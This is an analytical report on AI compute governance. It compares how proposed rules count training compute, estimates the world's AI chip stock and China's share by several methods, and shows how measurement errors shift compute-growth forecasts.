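In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce those outputs, and train the student. All four documents count the student's training. The rules differ most on the teacher's training, which often uses the most compute.

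Casper and colleagues argue that a model's compute total should include the compute used to train any model it was distilled from, and they use DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Part of V3's ability came from distilling a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but V3's stated cost of less than $6 million didn't cover R1's training. The figure therefore understates the full cost of producing a model like V3.

There is a similar dispute about reward models, which score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train one. The European Commission excludes this training but doesn't list running the reward model as an exclusion, so running it probably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues include the reward model's training only when it and the main model improve each other as they train, because then neither process makes sense alone.

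### Failed runs, reused models and safety work

Most developers train versions they never release. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't count the compute used for these because the final model doesn't explicitly contain anything from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and treat such experiments as contributions to the field as a whole. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique.

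It is unclear whether this exemption applies when a developer trains five candidate models and releases the best. The annex doesn't mention this case. If the developer had instead generated five answers and trained a model on the best one, the annex would count the computation for all five answers, because all were needed to make the selection. The same reasoning would count all five models, but a developer could argue that its staff used the other four only to learn which model to choose. Casper and colleagues would count all five models.

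When one company fine-tunes another's model, regulators have to decide whose compute goes into the total. Under the European Commission's annex, a developer that starts from existing parameters adds the compute used to train them. The guidelines also include a separate compute test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. Casper and colleagues would let the company doing the fine-tuning leave out the compute used to train a free, open base model, partly because it often can't find out how much was used. They add that regulators may want a special rule where the base model is already above the threshold, since modest further training can change a capable model substantially.

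The rules also differ when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the compute of the largest model, 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that this rule could hide compute. Under the annex, the developer would count the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP.

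The documents also disagree about whether to count computation used for safety work. Casper and colleagues exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage such work. A developer claiming the exemption would have to justify it in an auditable report. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption, because safety training can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. The European Commission exempts testing that doesn't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but counts any training that changes the parameters.

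Number formats are much less disputed. The three documents that have a rule count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore double its count on the same chips in the same time, and the larger count reflects a real gain.

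For an experimental very-low-precision design that stores each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual 6ND might fall to as little as 0.16ND, because each operation uses about 38 times less energy. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and discounting operations that use less energy contradicts their own rule that every operation counts equally.

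### The methods and margin in the EU annex

The European Commission lets developers calculate the total from chip use or from the model's design, whichever suits the activity. They may also choose another method, but whichever they use, the result must in their best judgement be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission says it allows the 30% margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example when a developer makes its estimate before training ends.

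A report of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean that the actual figure is anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. This margin is six times the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for approximations, but it may still be too narrow. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the higher estimate was on average about 1.4 times the lower. If a developer reports the lower figure and the higher one is correct, the actual compute is about 40% more than reported. Outsiders made many of these estimates, and developers have better data, so a developer's own two figures should usually be closer.

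To reduce this problem, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. They specify the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex, but the two means differ by only about 1% when one estimate is 1.4 times the other. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. Unless the regulator asked for these operations, a model with a full total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then be reported as about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

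The European Commission also treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. One of the annex's worked examples, an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, comes to about 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%, but would come to about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP at 40%.

A footnote on the 6ND formula appears to contain a mistake. According to the footnote, the formula works for models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the context length in tokens. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that threshold tens of millions of times over, yet attention adds about 67% to its compute. The test works with the model's width in place of its parameter count, which is probably what the drafters meant.

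The annex also defines training compute in two ways. Developers use the cumulative total to find out whether a model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, they count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer could therefore correctly report two totals for one model under the same guidelines.

### One model, three totals

The next table uses invented figures for a model with 100 billion active parameters that a developer pre-trains on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. The narrow rule counts only the computation that updates parameters. The middle rule follows the Commission's annex, interpreted to include running a teacher or reward model. The broad rule is close to the principles of Casper and colleagues.

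| Activity (invented figures, in 10²⁴ FLOP) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Parameter updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | – | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Generating private synthetic data | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Running the teacher | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the reward model | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
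| Training the teacher | – | – | 12.0 |
| Training the reward model | – | – | 0.3 |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | – | – | 2.5 |
| Small experiments | – | – | 1.5 |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | – | – | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **7.8** | **11.2** | **28.3** |

The narrow total of 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The middle total is just above it, and the broad total is nearly three times the threshold. Most of the gap between the narrow and middle totals comes from generating attempts and data, and most of the gap between the middle and broad totals comes from training the teacher.

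Small differences between rules can also matter near the threshold. Under Erben and colleagues' test, the developer would leave out the reusable synthetic data and report 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. The Commission's permitted error adds to the uncertainty, because it would allow the developer to estimate the middle total at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP even though the true figure, 11.2 × 10²⁴, is 24% higher.

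Epoch AI's database, the best-known public one, uses yet another rule. It counts pre-training and post-training but not other uses such as synthetic data generation. If post-training includes the generated attempts, the database would list this model at about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who uses it to identify models covered by the EU's rules will probably miss some near the threshold.

### Why the choice matters more than it used to

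When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so including or excluding the rest made little difference to the total. Epoch AI and co-authors from Google DeepMind argue that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have since made pre-training compute a weaker measure of what a model can do.

Distillation can pass on much of a "teacher" model's ability to a "student" model with a small fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% as much compute. Meta later used distillation from a larger model to train the small and mid-sized versions of Llama 4. The student's own training compute is therefore a poor measure of the capability it gained from the teacher.

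Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems step by step. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77% after extra training that probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This example is weaker because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute for each answer.

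Adding the compute for reasoning training to the total would fix only part of this problem. If an operation used there improves the model more than one used in pre-training, two models with equal totals may still differ greatly in ability. Weighting the operations would require knowing how much each kind contributes and how they interact, which Epoch AI says researchers don't yet understand well. Epoch AI still considers compute totals useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, since the most capable models will probably continue to be among those trained with the most compute.

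Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat the same problem as one of legal drafting. They identify several ways a model can become more capable without a matching rise in the compute the law counts, including fine-tuning, building on earlier models and using more compute for inference. The US executive order, still in force when they wrote, didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Neither the order nor the AI Act explained how to treat a model derived from another one below the threshold.

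They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant improvement in their data from roughly that point. For a model derived from an earlier one, they recommend that regulators account for the compute the developer saved, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten.

An adjustment of that size would replace a count of operations with an estimate of how much compute the model would have needed if it had been trained another way. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings. A regulator who multiplied a total by an uncertain factor of up to ten would lose much of the precision that makes compute attractive as a legal test. The Commission's later annex includes fine-tuning and reused parameters without applying such a factor.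 It still excludes the training of teacher models and any compute used after deployment.

### Broad counting and its costs

The main argument for counting broadly is that exempting an activity gives developers near the threshold a reason to move work into it or to describe other work as exempt. Casper and colleagues expect any narrow definition to have this effect, and a rule that covers the whole project makes such avoidance harder. They would also set a separate threshold for development cost, because a developer could replace machine-generated data with purchased human-written data, which uses no compute.

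But a broad total requires records that developers may not have. Erben and colleagues suspect that companies track compute less formally than a regulator would require. Someone also has to assign each experiment to one model, even if its results informed three. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may know only what it paid. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price of compute. Such estimates are reasonable for small items, but the compute used to train the teacher model could be the largest item in the total.

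Broad rules also count some work more than once when models' totals are added. If the teacher in the invented example trained four students, each student's total would include the teacher's 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sum of the four totals would then include 48 × 10²⁴ FLOP of teacher training, four times the amount the developer did. Similarly, DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on V3's pre-trained parameters, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice.

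Double counting is a serious error for a forecaster estimating how much compute the industry used. It matters less for a legal threshold, which applies to one model at a time. The bigger problem for a threshold is that broad counting can cover models of little concern. A student model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Counting the hypothetical teacher's training as well would put the student over the EU's threshold, although the student's own training used only a thousandth as much compute as the teacher's. DistilBERT shows that a student can perform better than its own training compute suggests, but a very small model is unlikely to match a teacher a hundred times its size.

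Changing the rule would also make new estimates harder to compare with earlier ones, which mostly cover pre-training and post-training. The invented model's broad total is 3.6 times its narrow one. If compute doubles every six months, switching from the narrow rule to the broad one would look like eleven months of growth.

The middle rule seems the best of the three for a threshold on individual models. It includes the generated attempts and data that have become a large part of training, and most of that computation runs on chips the developer controls or pays for. However, it leaves out the teacher's compute. Casper and colleagues suggest requiring an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption, which would help under any of the three rules. A regulator could then see the teacher's compute without adding it to the student's total, and a forecaster could leave out items that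 would make the total inconsistent with the historical series. The developer would still decide how to label each item, including whether an abandoned run was an experiment or an early stage of the released model.

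## Counting the world's AI chips and data centres

Counting the world's AI chips gives only a rough idea of their total computing power, because the chips differ so much in speed. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 17 times as many operations per second as its H20, and the company was selling both in early 2025.

### Adding unlike chips together

The usual way to add up different AI chips is to convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of chips sold or shipped by the main designers, divides each chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. It then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because it believes the major developers now train with 8-bit numbers,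 and many companies also use them for inference.

US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 this gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives almost the same TPP, 15,824, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. For the same reason, TPP and H100e give similar ratios between most chips. For example, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, according to a report by the research firm Bernstein that Epoch AI cites. That is 15% of the H100's TPP, and an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e.

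Both measures rely on published specifications, which can conflict. One report puts the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which equals 0.26 H100e and a TPP of 4,096. Bernstein puts the TPP at 4,493. A slide attributed to a Cambricon founder lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make the TPP 5,520, about 35% above the lowest figure.

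Neither measure includes memory or networking. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e because they do arithmetic at the same speed. The H800 also counts as one, although Nvidia slowed its links to other chips to comply with the US export rules of October 2022, which set thresholds for the speed of those links as well as for arithmetic.

The H20 is the reverse case, with little arithmetic speed but very fast memory, which suits inference. Nvidia designed it after the US tightened its limits on the arithmetic speed of exported chips in October 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article that adds up the country's chips by source, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100e. The article argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100,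 the article's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e.

### Counting from sales

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, but publicly traded ones report their revenue. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from the H20. Epoch AI estimates that each one cost between $10,000 and $13,000 that year, so Nvidia sold roughly 350,000 to 460,000 of them.

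Revenue figures for individual chip models are seldom available. Nvidia reports one quarterly figure for all its data-centre computing products, and Epoch AI uses remarks from the company's earnings calls to estimate each chip's share. The price per chip is also uncertain, because Nvidia sells both bare chips and complete servers. By 2024, most reports put a bare H100 in the low to mid $20,000s, while public listings for complete servers came to about $35,000 per chip.

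In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the model's combined total in H100e was about 7% below the total from Huang's figures. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, twice the number of chips, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

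Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, so the estimate starts with Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that share to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. It estimates that a TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000, though one research firm put the price at $8,000. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 chips at the higher price and 125,000 at the lower one.

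For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' shipment figures, which diverge widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*), and Bernstein expected 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, but it may cover only chips made entirely within China, and Huawei had also imported silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose figures are the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval excludes the Commerce Department's figure, so it depends on that figure covering only chips made entirely within China.

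Production limits provide a check on these estimates. Every AI chip needs silicon wafers, high-speed memory and specialised packaging, which only a few suppliers provide. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to calculate the components that a sales estimate implies and compare them with what suppliers could have produced. Huawei's main limit is its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC. SemiAnalysis writes that SMIC gives Huawei's Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity because many of those it makes are defective, though this could change quickly.

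In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, about twice New York City's average consumption. Servers, cooling and other equipment would roughly double the power draw. The database's documentation now puts the total at about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold in 2025.

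According to Epoch AI's latest update, from October 2026, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

For most of the 90% intervals in the database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The total leaves out chips from smaller designers, including Meta and Microsoft, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It also includes chips that have failed or been retired, though these make little difference while most of the stock is so new. Chips are counted on delivery, which may be before a building with enough power is ready for them.

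### Counting from buildings

Data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and give off so much heat. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and permits, and then studies satellite images. Three features distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In the US, operators normally need an air-quality permit for the generators, and the permit states how many there are and how much power each can supply. The generators' total capacity often indicates the site's peak demand, but some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they use.

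Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The building's permit states the flow of cooling water, which a standard conversion puts at 212 MW. Dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the IT power, the power available to the computing equipment.

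The method doesn't always work well. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Overall, about 80% of the estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

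Other analysts can't easily repeat the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis makes a similar model available only to paying customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method, but without explaining in detail how to read the images.

By September 2026 the tracking covered 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November Epoch AI estimated that the sites held 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the share is calculated from two uncertain estimates, the compute at the sites and the world total based on chip sales. Many smaller data centres are missing, and most of the tracked sites are in the US. The largest in November was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of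 IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### From megawatts to chips at Colossus 2

The second-largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI calculates in *Colossus 2* that by June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power.

Converting this to chips requires the power per chip. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 "GB200 processors" using 210 MW. That is 1.91 kilowatts each, including a share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 2.18 kilowatts. Each chip peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The calculation then runs:

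850 MW ÷ 2.18 kW ≈ 390,000 chips

390,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

1.95 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 985,000 H100e

The filing gives a somewhat higher figure. It lists a second cluster of 110,000 chips and a planned expansion of at least 220,000, which brings the total to 440,000 chips, or 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI uses this figure and puts the site's IT power at 946 MW. The cooling estimate is close, at about 11% lower, but both calculations take the power of each chip from the filing.

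Nobody outside the company counted the chips. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceXAI had completed the expansion because the cooling equipment and gas turbines could support it. The figure in the filing is also ambiguous, because "GB200" can refer to a unit containing two B200 chips. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips when they give such numbers, but if this figure refers to pairs, the count would double.

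Satellite images can also expose exaggerated claims about capacity. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when the images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's timeline puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in January 2026, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

A data centre's power capacity is a poor guide to its compute unless the type of chip is known. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because its Ascend chips do less arithmetic for the same power. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Nvidia's newest chips would overstate its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

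Often nobody has disclosed the type of chip in a data centre, so Epoch AI infers it from what its chip ownership estimates show the company was buying one quarter earlier. Epoch AI's estimates come from the sales data, so any mistake about which chips a company bought will carry over to the figures for its data centres.

### Amazon's chips by three methods

Amazon's Trainium2 chip offers a rare chance to check an estimate against a disclosed total. Amazon designs the chip for its own cloud and doesn't report revenue from selling it, so researchers can't use revenue to estimate how many there are. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, mainly from evidence about data centres, that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million.

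Epoch AI has also published a reworked version of the data-centre calculation. It starts with about 1 million chips at two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It assumes that these sites hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true figure is near the bottom of the range.

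A forecast based on production came closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Adding production in 2024, which SemiAnalysis estimated at about a quarter of 2025's, brings the total to about 1.4 million. The closer match may be partly luck, since the forecast was almost a year old when Amazon gave its number. But the building method was also weak here because it extrapolated from two visible sites to all of Amazon's data centres by guessing how much of the total Anthropic used.

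### Lists of clusters and national shares

Researchers can also compile a list of computing clusters from announcements, news reports and other public records. Pilz and colleagues did this in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the US had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset, China had 15%, and Britain, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. Their data became part of a database that now holds over 500 clusters and lists each one's performance, hardware type, location, cost and power.

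The list covers only 10 to 20% of the performance of all GPU clusters, according to its documentation, as cited in *Epoch AI*, a Tech Jacks Solutions brief on the database. The national shares therefore depend heavily on who discloses their clusters. If Chinese companies announce a smaller fraction of their clusters than American companies do, the 15% figure is too low.

Economists at the US Federal Reserve used the same source to compare countries' cluster capacity up to July 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). They treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. A second chart shows planned clusters up to 2030 but omits China.

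Customs records don't depend on companies announcing anything. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there. This method covers far more of the world's chips than the list of clusters, but records of legal trade will miss smuggled chips or assign them to the wrong country.

Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with any of these. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a government target of 300 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers. The national statistics include ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so nobody can convert this total into H100e without knowing the mix. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 × 10¹⁸ operations per second by the end of 2025. That equals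 about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers don't report sales, so estimates of smuggling rest on court cases, press reports and traders' accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000.

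ChinaTalk extended the calculation to 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The median was initially 240,000 H100e. It rose 30%, to 312,000, when ChinaTalk revised the inputs because of a single case, prosecutors' allegations about executives of the server maker Supermicro involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

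For the two years combined, ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. ChinaTalk got this range by adding the low ends of the two yearly ranges and adding their high ends. That would be right only if the errors in the two years always went in the same direction, so the 90% range for the total should be somewhat narrower.

Epoch AI's estimate of the total through 2025 is higher, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. It combines evidence on diversion, or how chips leave the legal supply chain, with evidence on resale, or how many chips dealers inside China handle. Smugglers must both divert and resell each chip, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to about the same total, and their ranges do overlap substantially. The diversion estimate starts from a list of allegations and adjusts for false ones and for undiscovered cases,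 though the second adjustment is bound to be partly a guess.

Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. An H100 with its share of a server costs $35,000, so the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 H100s. Smuggled chips probably cost more, which would lower the number, but the estimate covers only one smuggling route.

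### China's total

Several of these methods produce a figure for China's AI compute as a whole.

| Method | China's total in H100e | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up every source of supply (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | Chips in China and chips rented abroad |
| Working back from the needs of Chinese models (ChinaTalk) | About 2.8 million | Compute used to train and serve the models |
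| Working back from smuggling, at about a third of the total (Epoch AI) | About 2 million | China's total compute through 2025 |
| Applying the 10% customs share to 20 million H100e (Epoch AI) | About 2 million | Chips that ended up in China, including those made there |
| Converting the figure from the official speech | 1.6 million if 16-bit, 0.8 million if 8-bit | AI compute at the end of 2025 |

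The 2.8 million and 2 million estimates differ mostly because ChinaTalk's total includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The other 1.8 million are inside China and consist of 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese designers. Replacing the smuggling figure with Epoch AI's 660,000 brings the domestic total to 2 million.

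This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for most of the legal imports from Epoch AI, so an error in Epoch's figures would affect several rows of the table. The estimate based on what Chinese models need is a better test, because its author worked separately from the other writer until they compared results at the end. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

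Satellite tracking can't yet produce a total for China. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is about 4% of 2 million, and analysts would have to find many more sites of that size to account for the rest. Satellite tracking can still test claims about particular places, and it doesn't depend on honest reporting from China.

Even at the top of the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, China has far less AI compute than the US, but the range is too wide to show whether a change in export controls has worked. If a new rule cut China's supply by 300,000 H100e in a year, about a tenth of the central estimate, outsiders might not be able to detect the difference.

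### Who uses the chips, and for what

Counts of sales and buildings measure what companies own, but the companies that train the leading models rent much of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world total that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate project that tries to estimate how much compute each leading developer uses.

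Rental contracts are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but doesn't say how they divide the site's 1.11 million H100e. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Governments could learn more by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, or by checking where chips are.

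Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a building is running. At Horinger, analysts looked for blurred colours on the cooling fans, which indicate that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for cars parked outside. These signs suggest that the building is in use, but they don't show how many of its chips are. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the whole district around the site.

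Published capacity figures therefore give the most power a site can draw and the peak speed of its chips, before any allowance for utilisation.

Outside observers cannot see what the chips compute. If Colossus 2 trained a model at 40% of its 8-bit peak, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three hours, and the sales records and satellite images would look the same as if it were serving customers.

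## How measurement errors affect compute forecasts

A compute forecast usually has four steps. The forecaster collects estimates of the compute used in past training runs and fits a growth rate to them. She then checks whether spending, chip production and electricity can support that growth, and converts the projected compute into a level of capability or a date. Errors at each step carry over to the next, but some affect the forecast far more than others.

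Most projections assume exponential growth. If today's largest run takes C₀ FLOP and the record grows by a factor of g each year, the record after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

and it reaches a target C* after

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g

years. An error in C₀ moves the date by a fixed amount however distant the target is, while an error in g does more damage the further ahead the forecaster looks.

### How the measured trend changed

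The first widely used growth rate came in 2018 from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI had about 15 data points and aimed to estimate each to within a factor of 2 or 3. Errors of that size hardly affect the doubling time, which would have been about 3.7 months if the true rise was only 100,000-fold.

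Four years later, Jaime Sevilla and co-authors studied more than 120 systems and found a much slower rate. Compute had doubled about every six months since the deep-learning era began around 2010, according to Epoch AI's summary of their paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time gives 17.6 doublings, or about 205,000-fold growth. A six-month doubling time gives ten doublings, or 1,024-fold growth, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 200.

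Much of the change came from the choice of models and years. In the 2022 data, compute doubled every 3.7 months across the 31 models from AlexNet to the end of 2017, so the two teams roughly agreed about the period they both covered. But compute for the largest systems released after that doubled only about every nine months.

The Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had an outsized effect on estimates of compute growth. DeepMind trained them in 2017 with far more compute than earlier systems had used. They make growth look faster in OpenAI's data, where they come near the end, and slower in later studies, where they come near the start of the recent period. By one estimate, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, while OpenAI's trend implied about 550 times as much.

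Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to May 2024 and showed how much the result depends on the choice of models. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released.

| Models and period | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012 to 2017 | 11.5× | 205,000× |
| Milestone systems in the 2022 study, from about 2010 | 4× | 1,000× |
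| All notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 1,200× |
| Frontier models after 2018, without the two Go programs | 4.2× | 1,300× |
| Frontier models after 2018, with the two Go programs | 3.3× | 390× |
| All notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 77,000× |
| Ten largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3,100× |

The figure of 9.5 for language models probably reflects a late start. Developers first trained these models with much less compute than the largest systems in other fields, and the models caught up around 2020. Extrapolating from the catch-up period would greatly overstate later growth.

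Epoch AI summarises compute growth as 4 to 5 times a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch's research overview gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Over five years, the ends of that interval compound to increases of about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

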